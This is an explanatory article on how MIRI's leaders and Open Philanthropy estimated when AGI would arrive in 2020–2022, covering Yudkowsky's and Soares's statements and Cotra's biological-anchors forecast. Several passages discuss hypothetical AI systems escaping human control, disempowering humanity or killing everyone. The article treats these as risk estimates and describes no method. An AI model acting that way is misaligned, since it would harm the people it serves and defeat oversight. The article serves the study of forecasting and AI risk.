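# When MIRI expected artificial general intelligence, 2020–2022, and why

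## What is MIRI, and what does an AGI timeline claim?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works to keep advanced artificial intelligence from wiping out humanity. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work humans can. Between 2020 and 2022, MIRI's two leading figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, talked and planned as though AGI would arrive well before 2050, though they seldom named a year. In the same period, staff at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker and MIRI's biggest funder, produced a forecast centred on about 2050, and the two groups argued over it at length.

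### The people and the period

Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. They aimed to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. MIRI (2024) recalled in a strategy update that the founders had assumed greater intelligence would bring greater morality. The purpose the institute gave the tax authorities sounded more careful. According to the wiki *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, it was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Yudkowsky soon decided that the assumption about morality was wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to what people now call alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals match human values.

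MIRI took its present name in 2013 and worked mostly on the mathematics of the problem for the next few years. In 2017, according to its own history, trends in AI funding and progress made its leaders more worried that smarter-than-human AI might come fairly soon, and they added a line of research that involved more engineering. Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that this research had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. Over the next two years they looked for better plans, wrote up their background views and published long dialogues with other alignment researchers. Much of the evidence about their expectations comes from those write-ups.

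Soares was MIRI's executive director from 2015 to 2023. Yudkowsky was a senior research fellow and board member, but he had more influence than these titles suggest. When MIRI made him chair of the board in 2023, it said the new title better fitted "the de facto reality" that his views weighed heavily in its strategy.

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017), and changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). By then it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion, and it had been funding AI safety since 2015. In 2020 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $4.38 million, and MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million that year. The argument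 about AGI dates was therefore partly between MIRI and its main funder.

OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until 30 November 2022, so for almost all of this period the people in that argument had seen only narrower results. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, after learning partly from human games. AlphaZero (2017) learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, given only the rules. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019), a network trained to predict the next word of a text, could write a few roughly coherent paragraphs. GPT-3 (2020) was about a hundred times larger and could often pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. Codex (2021), a GPT model further trained on computer code, wrote short functions from a description in English. None of these systems could do an ordinary office job unsupervised. In a September 2021 group chat that MIRI later published, Yudkowsky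 said he was struck by how little design such general abilities seemed to need.

### The event and the distribution

People who disagree about when AI will arrive are sometimes predicting different events. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), by Open Philanthropy researcher Tom Davidson, defines AGI strictly, as a program or set of programs that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than the human would cost. A system that matched a good chemist but cost a million dollars an hour would not qualify.

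Open Philanthropy's main forecast estimated when transformative AI, rather than AGI, would arrive. The term goes back to Holden Karnofsky, one of the organisation's leaders, who defined it in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He wrote that AI would very likely qualify if it could do, at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016. It would also qualify if it could do everything human scientists do in developing some epoch-making technology. Karnofsky meant the term to be looser than AGI, since a system that read the scientific literature, formed hypotheses and designed experiments might transform the world while being useless at many things people do easily.

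If that is right, transformative AI should rarely, if ever, come after AGI. A person whose best guess for transformative AI is 2050 should then expect AGI in 2050 or later. Their disagreement with someone who expects AGI well before 2050 is therefore larger than the gap between the two dates.

A timeline, in the sense used in this debate, is a probability distribution over the year in which AGI arrives. People usually quote only its median, the year by which they think AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. The median leaves out a lot. Take two invented forecasters, Ann and Ben, who write down their views at the start of 2021:

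| Chance that AGI has arrived by the end of | Ann | Ben |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | 10% | 1% |
| 2030 | 25% | 3% |
| 2040 | 40% | 10% |
| 2050 | 50% | 50% |
| 2060 | 58% | 90% |
| 2150 | 90% | over 99% |

Ann and Ben both have a median of 2050, so both could truthfully tell a journalist that they expect AGI "around 2050". But Ann thinks there is a 25% chance of AGI within the next ten years, the period they both have to plan for, while Ben thinks the chance is 3%. Ann also thinks it is far more likely than Ben does that AGI will take more than a century.

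This spread is usually reported as a credible interval, a range of years that contains a stated share of someone's probability. An 80% interval normally leaves out a tenth of the probability at each end, so Ann's runs from 2025 to 2150 and Ben's from 2040 to 2060. Without the interval, or at least one more point on the curve, a median is little help in judging whether AGI might come in the next few years.

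Davidson's estimates show that a timeline can lack a useful median. His central estimate was 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100, which puts the halfway point, if there is one, somewhere after 2100. He also wrote that other reasonable inputs would put the 2036 figure anywhere between 1% and 18%. That range reflects doubt about which assumptions to use when estimating the probability of AGI by 2036, and is not a credible interval for the date AGI arrives. Davidson meant his estimates as a starting point. He based them on the time, number of researchers and computation that had gone into AI, and on the fact that nobody had yet built AGI, and deliberately left out what current systems could do. Someone impressed by GPT-3 could therefore accept his method and still end up with a much higher probability.

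Disagreement within a group is different from one person's uncertainty. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in the fall of 2023, the median answer was nine years to AGI and the mean was 14.6. Most answers were under ten years, but one researcher said 52, which helped raise the mean. These figures don't show how sure any of the researchers was, since a group could agree closely on nine years even if each member would have been only mildly surprised by three or thirty. The poll also came after ChatGPT, so it is poor evidence of what the same people thought in 2021.

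### Arrival, takeoff and catastrophe

An AGI timeline is a claim about when AGI will arrive. It is separate from claims about how fast AI will advance once it is close to human level and whether people will survive the result. Yudkowsky held strong views on all three, which is probably why readers tend to group them together.

In 2016, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more. That estimate concerns only when transformative AI might arrive, not whether the change would take months or decades, or whether it would be good.

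Takeoff is the course and speed of change from nearly human-level AI to AI far beyond human level. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky's main opponent on this subject, expected it to be fairly gradual and stated his view as a testable prediction. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander quoted Christiano's prediction that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, far outside anything in economic history, so "slow" takeoff is slow only compared with fast takeoff. Christiano gave fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. His prediction includes no calendar date, so it could come true in the 2030s or the 2130s.

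Yudkowsky's views on takeoff could also shift without any change in his dates. In the 2021 chat he distinguished a rapid gain in ability from "FOOM", his word for the runaway improvement he expected once an AI could redesign itself. He had once treated the two as nearly the same, but he now thought a rapid gain might come simply from more computing power. Since that could happen without FOOM, he found it more plausible than before that AI might stay for a while at an interesting level short of superintelligence (intellect far beyond a human's in nearly every domain).

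Yudkowsky told the same group that the obstacle to avoiding catastrophe was mainly technical. He argued that even if a handful of leading projects cooperated, none of them would know how to align a system powerful enough to stop the next group from building AGI and killing everyone "3 months or 2 years later". That argument applies equally to an AGI built in 2025 and one built in 2060, unless someone solves alignment in between. One participant, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, replied that he agreed with most of Yudkowsky's specific points but was much more optimistic, largely because he thought mathematical proof could constrain what an AI system does.

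If AGI arrived early, gradually and harmlessly, Yudkowsky would have been right about the date but wrong about extinction, which he cared about most. An early arrival would be evidence for short timelines, but not for the claim that AGI would cause extinction.

The difference is largest when a single sentence combines all three claims, as "the world ends before 2030" does. Yudkowsky has a bet on roughly those words with the economist Bryan Caplan. Under the terms that Caplan (2017) published, Caplan paid $100 up front, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if biological humans are still walking the Earth's surface, even if AGI arrives in 2027, takes over most office work in 2028 and kills a billion people in 2029. He also wins if someone deliberately used an AGI under their control to kill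 everyone.

A hypothetical example shows how much weaker the claim about AGI is than the claim about the end of the world. Ann gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. Suppose she gives it a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2029, the deadline in the bet. Suppose she also thinks that an AGI built by then would have an 80% chance of eventually killing everyone and, if it did, a 50% chance of doing so before the deadline. Her probability that AGI ends the world by the deadline is then 0.20 × 0.80 × 0.50, or 8%. Even though she is pessimistic about AI, this is less than half her probability that AGI arrives by then. Someone who gives an 8% chance that AGI ends the world by a certain date must give AGI at least an 8% chance of arriving by that date, but how much higher depends on the other two probabilities, which people rarely state.

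### Why the date mattered to MIRI

In the 2020 update, Soares gave timing as part of the reason MIRI abandoned the 2017 project as its main effort. The work was going too slowly, given how far off he and Yudkowsky thought AGI might be and how hard they thought alignment was. He wrote that alignment research "is working under a deadline", and that a project that cannot finish in time should be replaced by one that might. MIRI did not say when it thought the deadline was.

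A year later, Yudkowsky similarly described the time left before AGI as a common resource that AI researchers use up whenever they publish a result that helps others build it. When an anonymous participant in the chat objected that big problems get solved by solving many small ones, Yudkowsky did not dispute the general point. He suspected that the participant had longer timelines and thought alignment was easier than he did. Solutions to small problems add up "over decades", and Yudkowsky did not expect to have that long.

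The slower a remedy is, the more its value depends on when AGI arrives. By January 2024 Soares and Yudkowsky both thought that humanity should first make people more capable, for instance by uploading human minds into computers, and leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. Biological enhancement would take at least a generation. A commenter on the forum post *New cause area human intelligence amplification* pointed out that an enhanced child born today would need 20 to 25 years to become an active researcher, so a child born in 2021 would start work between 2041 and 2046. Ben, who gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2040, could reasonably fund such a programme. Ann has less reason to, because she sees a 40% chance that AGI will arrive before the first of those children starts work.

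## What dates and probabilities did MIRI's staff give?

MIRI's staff gave very few dates or probabilities. The clearest figure from either of MIRI's leaders came from Soares, who wrote in 2021 that there was about an 85% chance that dangerously capable AI would be possible and affordable by 2070. Between 2017 and 2022, Yudkowsky seems to have published no probability for AGI by a particular year, apart from what can be inferred from his bets. He did once acknowledge that he behaved like someone whose median was well before 2050.

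Three entries in the table below come from posts in which MIRI explained its plans to supporters: *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), *2018 update our new research directions* (2018) and the 2020 update. Soares's figures come from his *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), notes on a report by Joe Carlsmith, an analyst at Open Philanthropy. Yudkowsky's remark about his median comes from his *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an essay attacking Open Philanthropy's forecast. The first row, from 2016, is a baseline.

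| Date | Speaker | Event | Statement | Kind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2016 | Yudkowsky | AGI | His plans suit a horizon of 8 to 40 years | Range read off his own plans |
| April 2017 | MIRI | AGI | Medium-to-high probability of none by 2035, but more weight before 2035 than a year or two earlier | Words, no number |
| November 2018 | MIRI | AGI | Many staff think short timelines "at least plausible" | Hint |
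| December 2020 | MIRI (Soares) | AGI | Work is too slow, given how far off AGI may be | Hint |
| 2021 | Soares | Planning, strategically aware AI becomes feasible and affordable | About 85% by 2070 | Number |
| 2021 | Soares | AGI | Above 80% in the next half-century or so | Number |
| December 2021 | Yudkowsky | AGI | His behaviour implies a median "well before 2050" | Upper limit on a median |
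| December 2021 | Yudkowsky | End of the world, if deep learning is still the method | Probably "before say 2040(???)" | Conditional guess |
| Probably late 2022 | Rob Bensinger (see below) | AGI | Some MIRI people say 50% by about 2038; Yudkowsky is higher | A colleague's report |
| 2 December 2022 | Yudkowsky | Survival of a child conceived that day | A "fair chance" of reaching kindergarten | Hint |

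### MIRI's own statements, 2016 to 2020

In March 2016 Yudkowsky wrote that, if forced to infer a distribution from his own actions, he seemed to be planning for AGI in 8 to 40 years, or 2024 to 2056. He explained the range partly by what he could do about AGI. He thought he could accomplish very little in under eight years, and that he would probably have to replan anyway if AGI took longer than forty. So the range is a planning horizon, not a credible interval for when he expected AGI.

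MIRI gave a year for AGI in only one of the three posts, the April 2017 update. Rob Bensinger, who had taken over much of MIRI's public communication, wrote it, and Soares was responsible for the ideas. Bensinger wrote that MIRI's researchers had no consensus, and that their combined estimate put "medium-to-high probability" on there being no AGI by 2035. But on average they gave AGI before 2035 a "moderately higher" probability than they had a year or two before.

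MIRI gave several reasons for the shift. AI research was attracting more money and talent, the top groups had made AGI an explicit goal, and research groups associated with AGI looked more profitable. AlphaGo had also gone from losing to the weakest professional Go players to dominating the best ones within months, with no new conceptual breakthrough. That lowered MIRI's estimate of how many breakthroughs AI would need to match humans in other areas.

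This wording is hard to convert into a number. If "medium-to-high" means 50% to 80%, then the researchers' combined probability of AGI by 2035 was 20% to 50%, and their median was 2035 or later. If "medium" starts at 40%, the median could be a little earlier. The individual estimates seem never to have been published, and the combined estimate doesn't show how much they varied. Ten people who all say 35% have an average of 35%, and so do five who say 10% and five who say 60%. Since MIRI reported no consensus, the researchers were probably more like the second group, and Yudkowsky's and Soares's estimates could have been anywhere in the spread.

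The AGI estimate had no number that could later be checked, but MIRI did publish numerical forecasts about its own research. In the same update, Soares predicted how much progress MIRI would make in five areas during 2017, on a scale from 1 to 5, and Bensinger compared Soares's earlier predictions with the results. Of the ten predictions for 2015 and 2016, five were exactly right. The largest error was for 2016, when Soares expected limited progress (a 1) on how an agent can reason about smarter versions of itself, and MIRI scored the outcome as a 4.

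By November 2018 MIRI had stopped mentioning 2035. It reported only that many staff thought short timelines were at least plausible, and that there was "significant uncertainty and disagreement about timelines inside MIRI". It said this while explaining why it would now keep most of its research private by default. One worry was that insights into alignment might help other people build AGI faster. That worry mattered less if ordinary deep learning was already on the brink of AGI, since MIRI's ideas would have little time to influence anyone. But MIRI wasn't willing to publish openly if doing so was safe only on short timelines.

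So the new secrecy was partly a precaution in case AGI took a long time. MIRI also said it adopted the policy because it was "in a hurry" and writing things up for outsiders slowed its researchers down. An outsider could therefore have taken the policy as a sign that MIRI expected AGI soon or that it expected AGI to take a long time.

By 2019 there were rumours that MIRI's leaders privately expected AGI much sooner than they admitted, and one anonymous post accused them of predicting the destruction of the world within a decade. Someone who had heard similar things from at least two sources asked on a forum whether they were true. The replies mostly quoted public statements, including the ones from 2016, 2017 and 2018 above. The person who had asked said those quotes didn't sound like the private information they had in mind, and the exchange produced no figure.

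MIRI added no date in December 2020. Soares's complaint that the work was too slow shows that he and Yudkowsky expected AGI soon enough to give up on a three-year-old research programme, but that judgement also depended on how hard they thought alignment was. They could have called the programme too slow while expecting AGI in 2028, if it needed ten years, or in 2045, if it needed forty.

### Soares's 85%

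In his April 2021 report, Carlsmith broke the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070 into three steps. The first was that it would become possible and financially feasible to build AI that outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as science, strategy or persuasion; makes plans and carries them out; and understands fairly accurately what gaining power over people would let it do. Soares gave this step about 85%. He then gave 95% to such systems being much harder to build safely than unsafely, and another 95% to the unsafe ones disempowering humanity. Multiplied together, these come to 77%.

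Only the 85% is about timing. Soares's 77% is 23 points short of certainty. Of those points, 15 come from the possibility that the technology doesn't arrive by 2070, and about 8 from the possibility that it arrives and things go well enough. Soares said most of the hope in his estimate came from the possibility that "we have more time than I expect". When Carlsmith asked what would change if AGI came after 2070, Soares replied that he would give humanity much better odds.

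It is not entirely clear which event the 85% refers to. Soares warned that he would use his own idea of worrying AI instead of Carlsmith's. He meant AI that can sustain chains of thought long and deep enough to reach "the Scary Stuff", such as the design of lethal nanomachines. A few pages later he put the probability of AGI in the next half-century or so "above 80%", apparently as the same estimate. Carlsmith noticed the ambiguity and said he was open to a bet if Soares meant 85% for something as demanding as a single system that could easily kill everyone with nanotechnology, starting from roughly today's knowledge. A system that could do most office work by 2070 would be much easier to expect.

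We can't work out Soares's median from the 85% either. If the chance of AGI were the same every year from 2021 on, 85% by 2070 would mean 3.8% a year, a median of about 2039 and a 67% chance of AGI by 2050. But someone who expected the annual chance to rise could also say 85% by 2070 while giving 20% by 2040 and 50% by 2055, a later median than Open Philanthropy's forecast.

Soares probably wasn't that person. He wrote that he wouldn't be all that shocked to learn that some group was already on the brink of AGI. He added that he might have to wait 10 or 20 years for that news, but that "it could also be 2". This suggests he put a fair amount of probability on the 2020s and 2030s, but it's unclear how much, since most people wouldn't be shocked by something they had given a 10% chance. Carlsmith, whose timelines were longer, replied that he wouldn't be that shocked by five years, though two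 was "pushing it".

Soares described all these numbers as quick and dirty. He also thought they were, if anything, a bit too low.

### Yudkowsky, 2021 and 2022

Yudkowsky made only one statement about his median, in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* on 1 December 2021. After explaining why he avoided naming years, he acknowledged that his outward behaviour "seems to reveal a distribution whose median seems to fall well before 2050". Much of the essay consists of imaginary arguments with forecasters, beginning with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 had projected strong AI for about 2010. Yudkowsky held that AGI will come eventually, but that people almost never get the timing of a new technology right until it is about two years away, and often not then.

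This rules out a median of 2050 or later, but little else. Someone with a median of either 2028 or 2042 could have written it. It also doesn't show how spread out his probability was.

The essay also gives a second, conditional date. Yudkowsky wrote that if deep learning is still the method when the world ends, then the world probably ended "before say 2040(???)". He expected AGI to cause that end, so AGI would have to come earlier still. The condition itself favours early dates, because the longer the world lasts, the more time researchers have to replace deep learning with something else.

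An invented example shows why this isn't an overall median. Suppose Yudkowsky thought there was a 50% chance that deep learning would still be the method when the world ended, and in that case a 70% chance that the end would come before 2040. If he gave the other cases a 20% chance of ending by then, the total would be 35% plus 10%, or 45%, and his median would fall after 2040. A higher probability in either case could move it before 2040. The three question marks suggest that he didn't want anyone to rely much on the date.

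In the September 2021 group chat, which MIRI published two months later, Yudkowsky gave no year for AGI, only a gap of "3 months or 2 years" between the first group able to build it and the next. *AGI Ruin*, his June 2022 list of reasons to expect catastrophe, gives no date for AGI either. In it, he expected five other groups to be able to destroy the world two years after the leading group could.

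On 2 December 2022, two days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Yudkowsky guessed in a tweet that scaling up ChatGPT wouldn't be enough for AGI and that AGI "takes surprisingly long from here". He added that parents conceiving that day might have "a fair chance of their child living to see kindergarten". Such a child would be born around the end of August 2023. American children usually start kindergarten at five, so this one would start in the autumn of 2028, or in 2029 if its fifth birthday fell after the school's cutoff date.

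He wrote of a child's "fair chance" of surviving to kindergarten, but didn't give a number. If he meant 50%, he put the risk of AI killing everyone within about six years at 50%; if he meant 80%, he put it at 20%. The tweet may also have been a grim joke. But he was describing the reassuring case, in which AGI takes surprisingly long, and someone who expected AGI around 2045 would be unlikely to choose kindergarten as the milestone.

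### What colleagues reported

The most informative statement about Yudkowsky's median in these years is a forum reply evidently written by Bensinger, since its writer grouped himself with Yudkowsky and Soares as more pessimistic than Open Philanthropy. Someone had asked, probably in late 2022, for a readable introduction to AI risk that was as pessimistic as MIRI, whose view they gave as more than a 90% probability of AGI within 15 years. He called this "wildly too confident". He knew some people at MIRI who gave 50% by 2038 or so, and he believed that Yudkowsky was higher than 50% by then. He would "flatly not believe" anyone who told him that Yudkowsky had privately said 90% within 15 years.

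If Bensinger was right, Yudkowsky's probability of AGI by about 2038 was between 50% and 90%, so his median was earlier than 2038. This is Bensinger's belief about a colleague, but he had no obvious reason to distort the figure. His estimate is consistent with "well before 2050". In the same reply, he wrote that he didn't think timelines had much to do with why he, Soares and Yudkowsky were so much more pessimistic than Open Philanthropy's staff.

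MIRI attributed no dates or probabilities to its other researchers in any of the three updates. In 2020 it asked several researchers and research associates for highlights of their year. The update described work by Abram Demski, Evan Hubinger, Scott Garrabrant and Vanessa Kosoy, and a talk by Buck Shlegeris on his reasons for working on AI safety, but none of the descriptions includes a date for AGI. These people may not have shared Yudkowsky's view, since MIRI often mentioned internal disagreement. Jessica Taylor, who was on the research team in 2017 and later left, thought that lots of people were getting "freaked out about the world ending soon" and that they were wrong.

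### Outsiders' estimates of Yudkowsky's median

The person who had given MIRI's view as a 90% chance of AGI within 15 years was later unsure where the number came from. Their best guess was that they had based it on the largest number of years they had seen Yudkowsky mention and some comments on his April 2022 "death with dignity" post, which is about how unlikely humanity is to survive AGI. They accepted that this had been a bad reading. They had mistaken a high probability of extinction for a high probability of AGI by a particular date.

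Another forum writer listed Yudkowsky and MIRI among the people with much shorter timelines than Open Philanthropy, but admitted that Yudkowsky hadn't quantified his. The writer's evidence was that Yudkowsky had argued for a faster takeoff than Christiano did, and that popular forecasts on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, had a median of about 25 years. Neither is evidence of when he expected AGI, because a fast takeoff can begin in any decade and the LessWrong figure came from the forum's users, who posted their own distributions in a 2020 thread. When someone combined these and weighted them by votes, the median was June 2047, which is hardly "well before 2050".

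Two estimates from 2025 stay closer to what Yudkowsky wrote. In the first, a commenter concluded from Yudkowsky's remark about his median that he meant 2045 at the latest and more likely 2040. The commenter's only assumption was that "well" meant five or ten years. That's reasonable, and the estimate is for the right event, but the median could be much earlier than 2040 and still fit the remark.

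The commenter wanted to show that Yudkowsky had made a real prediction and could therefore criticise other people's. Someone replied that if his median was 2040, his disagreement with Open Philanthropy was tiny, because its forecast gave about a 25% chance by that year, compared with his 50%. The reply was right that two medians ten years apart can belong to distributions that overlap a great deal, but it understated the disagreement. A 25% chance is odds of one to three, while 50% is even odds, and the forecast was for transformative AI, which should come no later than AGI.

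The second estimate is 2029, "with very wide credible intervals". Its author combined four pieces of evidence:

- the remark about a median well before 2050;
- the kindergarten tweet;
- a March 2023 article in which Yudkowsky wrote about the grief of seeing a daughter lose her first tooth and thinking that she won't get to grow up, which the author took to mean about 2035;
- Yudkowsky's bets on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, that AI would wipe out humanity by 2030, at prices up to 40%.

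Only the first is about AGI. The other three are about people dying, and two of those are either undated or from 2023 or later. Getting a single median from them requires assuming that Yudkowsky's view hardly changed between 2021 and 2023, even though ChatGPT came out during that time. It also requires assuming that "a fair chance" means roughly even odds and that a price in play money is a sincere probability.

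To infer Yudkowsky's probability of AGI from his probability of extinction, we also need the probability he gave that an AGI built by 2030 would have killed everyone by then. If we take the 40% at face value and he put this second probability at 80%, his probability of AGI by 2030 was 50%, and the estimate of 2029 is about right. If he put it at 95%, his probability of AGI by 2030 was only 42%, so his median was later than 2030. If he put it at 50%, his probability of AGI by 2030 was 80%, and his median was probably several years before 2030. For the same bet, the more certain he was that AGI would kill everyone quickly, the later his AGI median must have been.

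Bensinger's report is consistent with Yudkowsky having a median of 2029, or of any other year before 2038. It counts against a median of 2040 to 2045, at least by late 2022. Yudkowsky's median could have been 2040 when he wrote the essay and several years earlier by the following year, but he published nothing that would show whether it changed.

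## How did Open Philanthropy arrive at 2050, and why did Yudkowsky reject the method?

Open Philanthropy's date came from Ajeya Cotra, one of its senior researchers. She estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, then worked out when someone could afford that much. Her median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. Yudkowsky thought her estimate of the computation was worthless, because nobody could work out from facts about brains and evolution how much the builders of AGI would need. By 2026 Cotra's date looked too late, mainly because algorithms had improved much faster than she assumed. Yudkowsky had warned of roughly this. He had also thought that nobody could repair a forecast of this kind, but changing Cotra's figure for algorithmic progress corrects much of the error in hers.

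### From a brain to a training run

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Cotra considered one route to transformative AI, which was to train a single very large model and run many copies of it. She meant a model that could speed up economic growth about tenfold, from roughly 3% a year to 30%. She measured computation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations such as multiplying two numbers. The largest training runs at the time used about 10²³ FLOP.

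According to Epoch AI's *Grokking "Forecasting TAI with biological anchors"* (2022), Cotra focused on computation because it is easy to measure and seemed to be what held AI back. Many deep learning designs were decades old but beat their rivals only once researchers had enough hardware to run them at scale.

Nobody knew how much computation a transformative model would need, so Cotra looked for clues in biology. The human brain shows that general intelligence is possible, and one can estimate how much computation it does. She called each biological quantity that she used as a starting point an anchor. The anchor she trusted most assumes a neural network somewhat more demanding than a brain, and she got from there to a training cost in four steps:

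1. A human brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Cotra assumed that human designs would be less efficient than the brain, and allowed ten times as much: 10¹⁶ FLOP for each "subjective second", the time a model takes to process what a person takes in during one second.
2. A network's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Judging by existing networks, one that does 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ of them. That is slightly fewer than the brain's synapses and about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3 had.
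3. Bigger networks need more training examples. Cotra's rule, which she fitted to existing systems, was 1,700 times the number of parameters raised to the power 0.8. For this network it gives about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ examples, or two per parameter.
4. Each example lasts for what she called the effective horizon, the time the model must run before anyone can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. For this anchor, the middle value was 8.8 hours, or 32,000 subjective seconds.

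The computation needed for training is the computation per second, times the seconds per example, times the number of examples. With these middle values it comes to 10¹⁶ × 3.2 × 10⁴ × 6.5 × 10¹⁴, or about 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP. Cotra used a range of values for every input, and her median for this anchor was lower, at 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, which is about 300 billion times what GPT-3 took.

The horizon was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. She found anything from one second to several years plausible. A model that handles customer calls could learn mostly by predicting the next few words of recorded conversations, so its horizon might be seconds. But Cotra thought a single transformative model would probably have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do, and the systems of 2020 were far less efficient. DeepMind's AlphaStar played the equivalent of 400,000 years of the video game StarCraft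 to reach a level that professional players reach in a few years. Evolution selected animals for how well they learned over whole lifetimes. Similarly, it might take months or years of experience to tell which of two models learns better. Researchers might shorten the horizon, though, by having people judge each step or by splitting long tasks into short ones.

### The six anchors

Cotra used six anchors in all. Three of them assume the same brain-like network and differ only in the horizon.

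| Anchor | Assumption about training | Median FLOP | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime | About 1,000 times what a brain does between birth and age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-like network, examples of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-like computation, but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes (750 million) | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-like network, examples of 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
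| Long horizon | Brain-like network, examples of 8.8 hours to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | As much as all nervous systems have done since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | – | 10% |

The two extremes are thirteen orders of magnitude apart, so the forecast depends heavily on how the anchors are weighted. Cotra gave the lifetime anchor only 5% of the weight because, if it were right, a company could probably have already trained a transformative model for $30 million to $1 billion. She also ruled out any amount of training computation below what AlphaStar had used, and lowered the probability of amounts up to 10,000 times larger, because someone would probably have noticed if so little were enough.

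The evolution anchor is a crude estimate. Cotra assumed that 10²¹ creatures were alive at any time, that each did as much computation as a nematode worm, and that this went on for 10¹⁶ seconds, which gives a total of about 10⁴¹ FLOP. She thought this was very likely to be enough for transformative AI, because AI had already matched some evolved abilities, such as recognising objects, with far less computation than evolution used. She gave a 10% chance that it wouldn't be enough, and assumed that in that case there would be no transformative AI this century.

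All these amounts are for the algorithms of 2020. Better algorithms would reduce them.

### From computation to a date

Cotra needed three more forecasts to turn FLOP into years. According to Epoch AI's summary, she assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years. She expected spending on the largest training runs to rise quickly until 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the world's richest country.

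At Cotra's optimistic estimate of about 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2020, the medium-horizon anchor's 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP would have cost $300 quadrillion, more than three thousand times the world's annual output. For the model to cost 1% of American GDP, about $200 billion, the price had to fall by a factor of 1.5 million, or between 20 and 21 halvings. If cheaper computing and better algorithms each halve the cost every two and a half years, together they halve it every 15 months, and the model becomes affordable around 2046. If better algorithms halve the cost every two years instead, the date is 2043, and if they take three years, it is 2048. This simplified calculation leaves out economic growth and assumes that someone is ready to spend the full 1% by then.

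With all the anchors combined, Cotra's model gave an 8% chance that a transformative model would be affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. She thought these estimates were too high for the near term, because the model left out obstacles such as regulation, and too low for the far future, because by then researchers would probably have found approaches other than scaling up the methods of 2020. Her own estimate was about 15% by 2036 and 50% by 2050.

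When Cotra released the work for comment in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she said her numbers were "very much in flux" and weren't Open Philanthropy's institutional view. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the report was the best thing anyone had written on the subject. He valued the framework more than the date, because anyone who disagreed with an input could substitute their own. He thought the computation requirement should be substantially lower.

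The 2050 date was also early compared with other formal models. When Epoch AI compared five of them, Cotra's, the one Yudkowsky criticized, gave the highest probability for 2050 and so came closest to his own view. The next highest probability was 25%, and Davidson's model gave 11%.

### Yudkowsky's three quantities

In his imaginary conversations with forecasters in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky argues that the date of AGI depends on three things:

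- how much computing power is available;
- how much people know about building minds;
- how much computing power it takes to build AGI at each level of knowledge.

The computing power available rises along a fairly smooth curve. The computing power needed for AGI falls as knowledge of AI grows, and AGI arrives when the two curves cross. That is why Yudkowsky was confident that AGI would come eventually. But he didn't think anyone could plot the growth of knowledge, because nobody has a sensible unit for it, or the fall in the computing power needed, because nobody knows how much hardware a given amount of knowledge would save. Without both, even a careful forecast of chip prices can't produce a reliable date.

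Cotra tried to fill the gap with biological anchors. Yudkowsky replied by comparing computation to power consumption. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that AGI should need 20 watts, or that it would arrive when engineers could supply a computer with that much power, because everybody knows that brains and chips use energy in completely different ways. Yudkowsky said they would use computation in equally different ways. Comparing them by FLOP looks more reasonable than comparing them by watts only because people know less about how brains compute than about how they burn sugar.

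The wattage comparison works against anyone who infers the answer directly from the brain's computation. It works less well against Cotra, because she relied on more than the fact that brains and computers can be measured in the same units. By 2020 researchers knew roughly how neural networks' performance improved with size and data, and she used those trends to get from the brain's computation to the amount of computation needed for training. Nobody had a comparable trend linking a computer's wattage to its intelligence. But she still needed her brain estimate to decide how large the network had to be, and her only evidence for that was the brain itself and some loose comparisons with animals.

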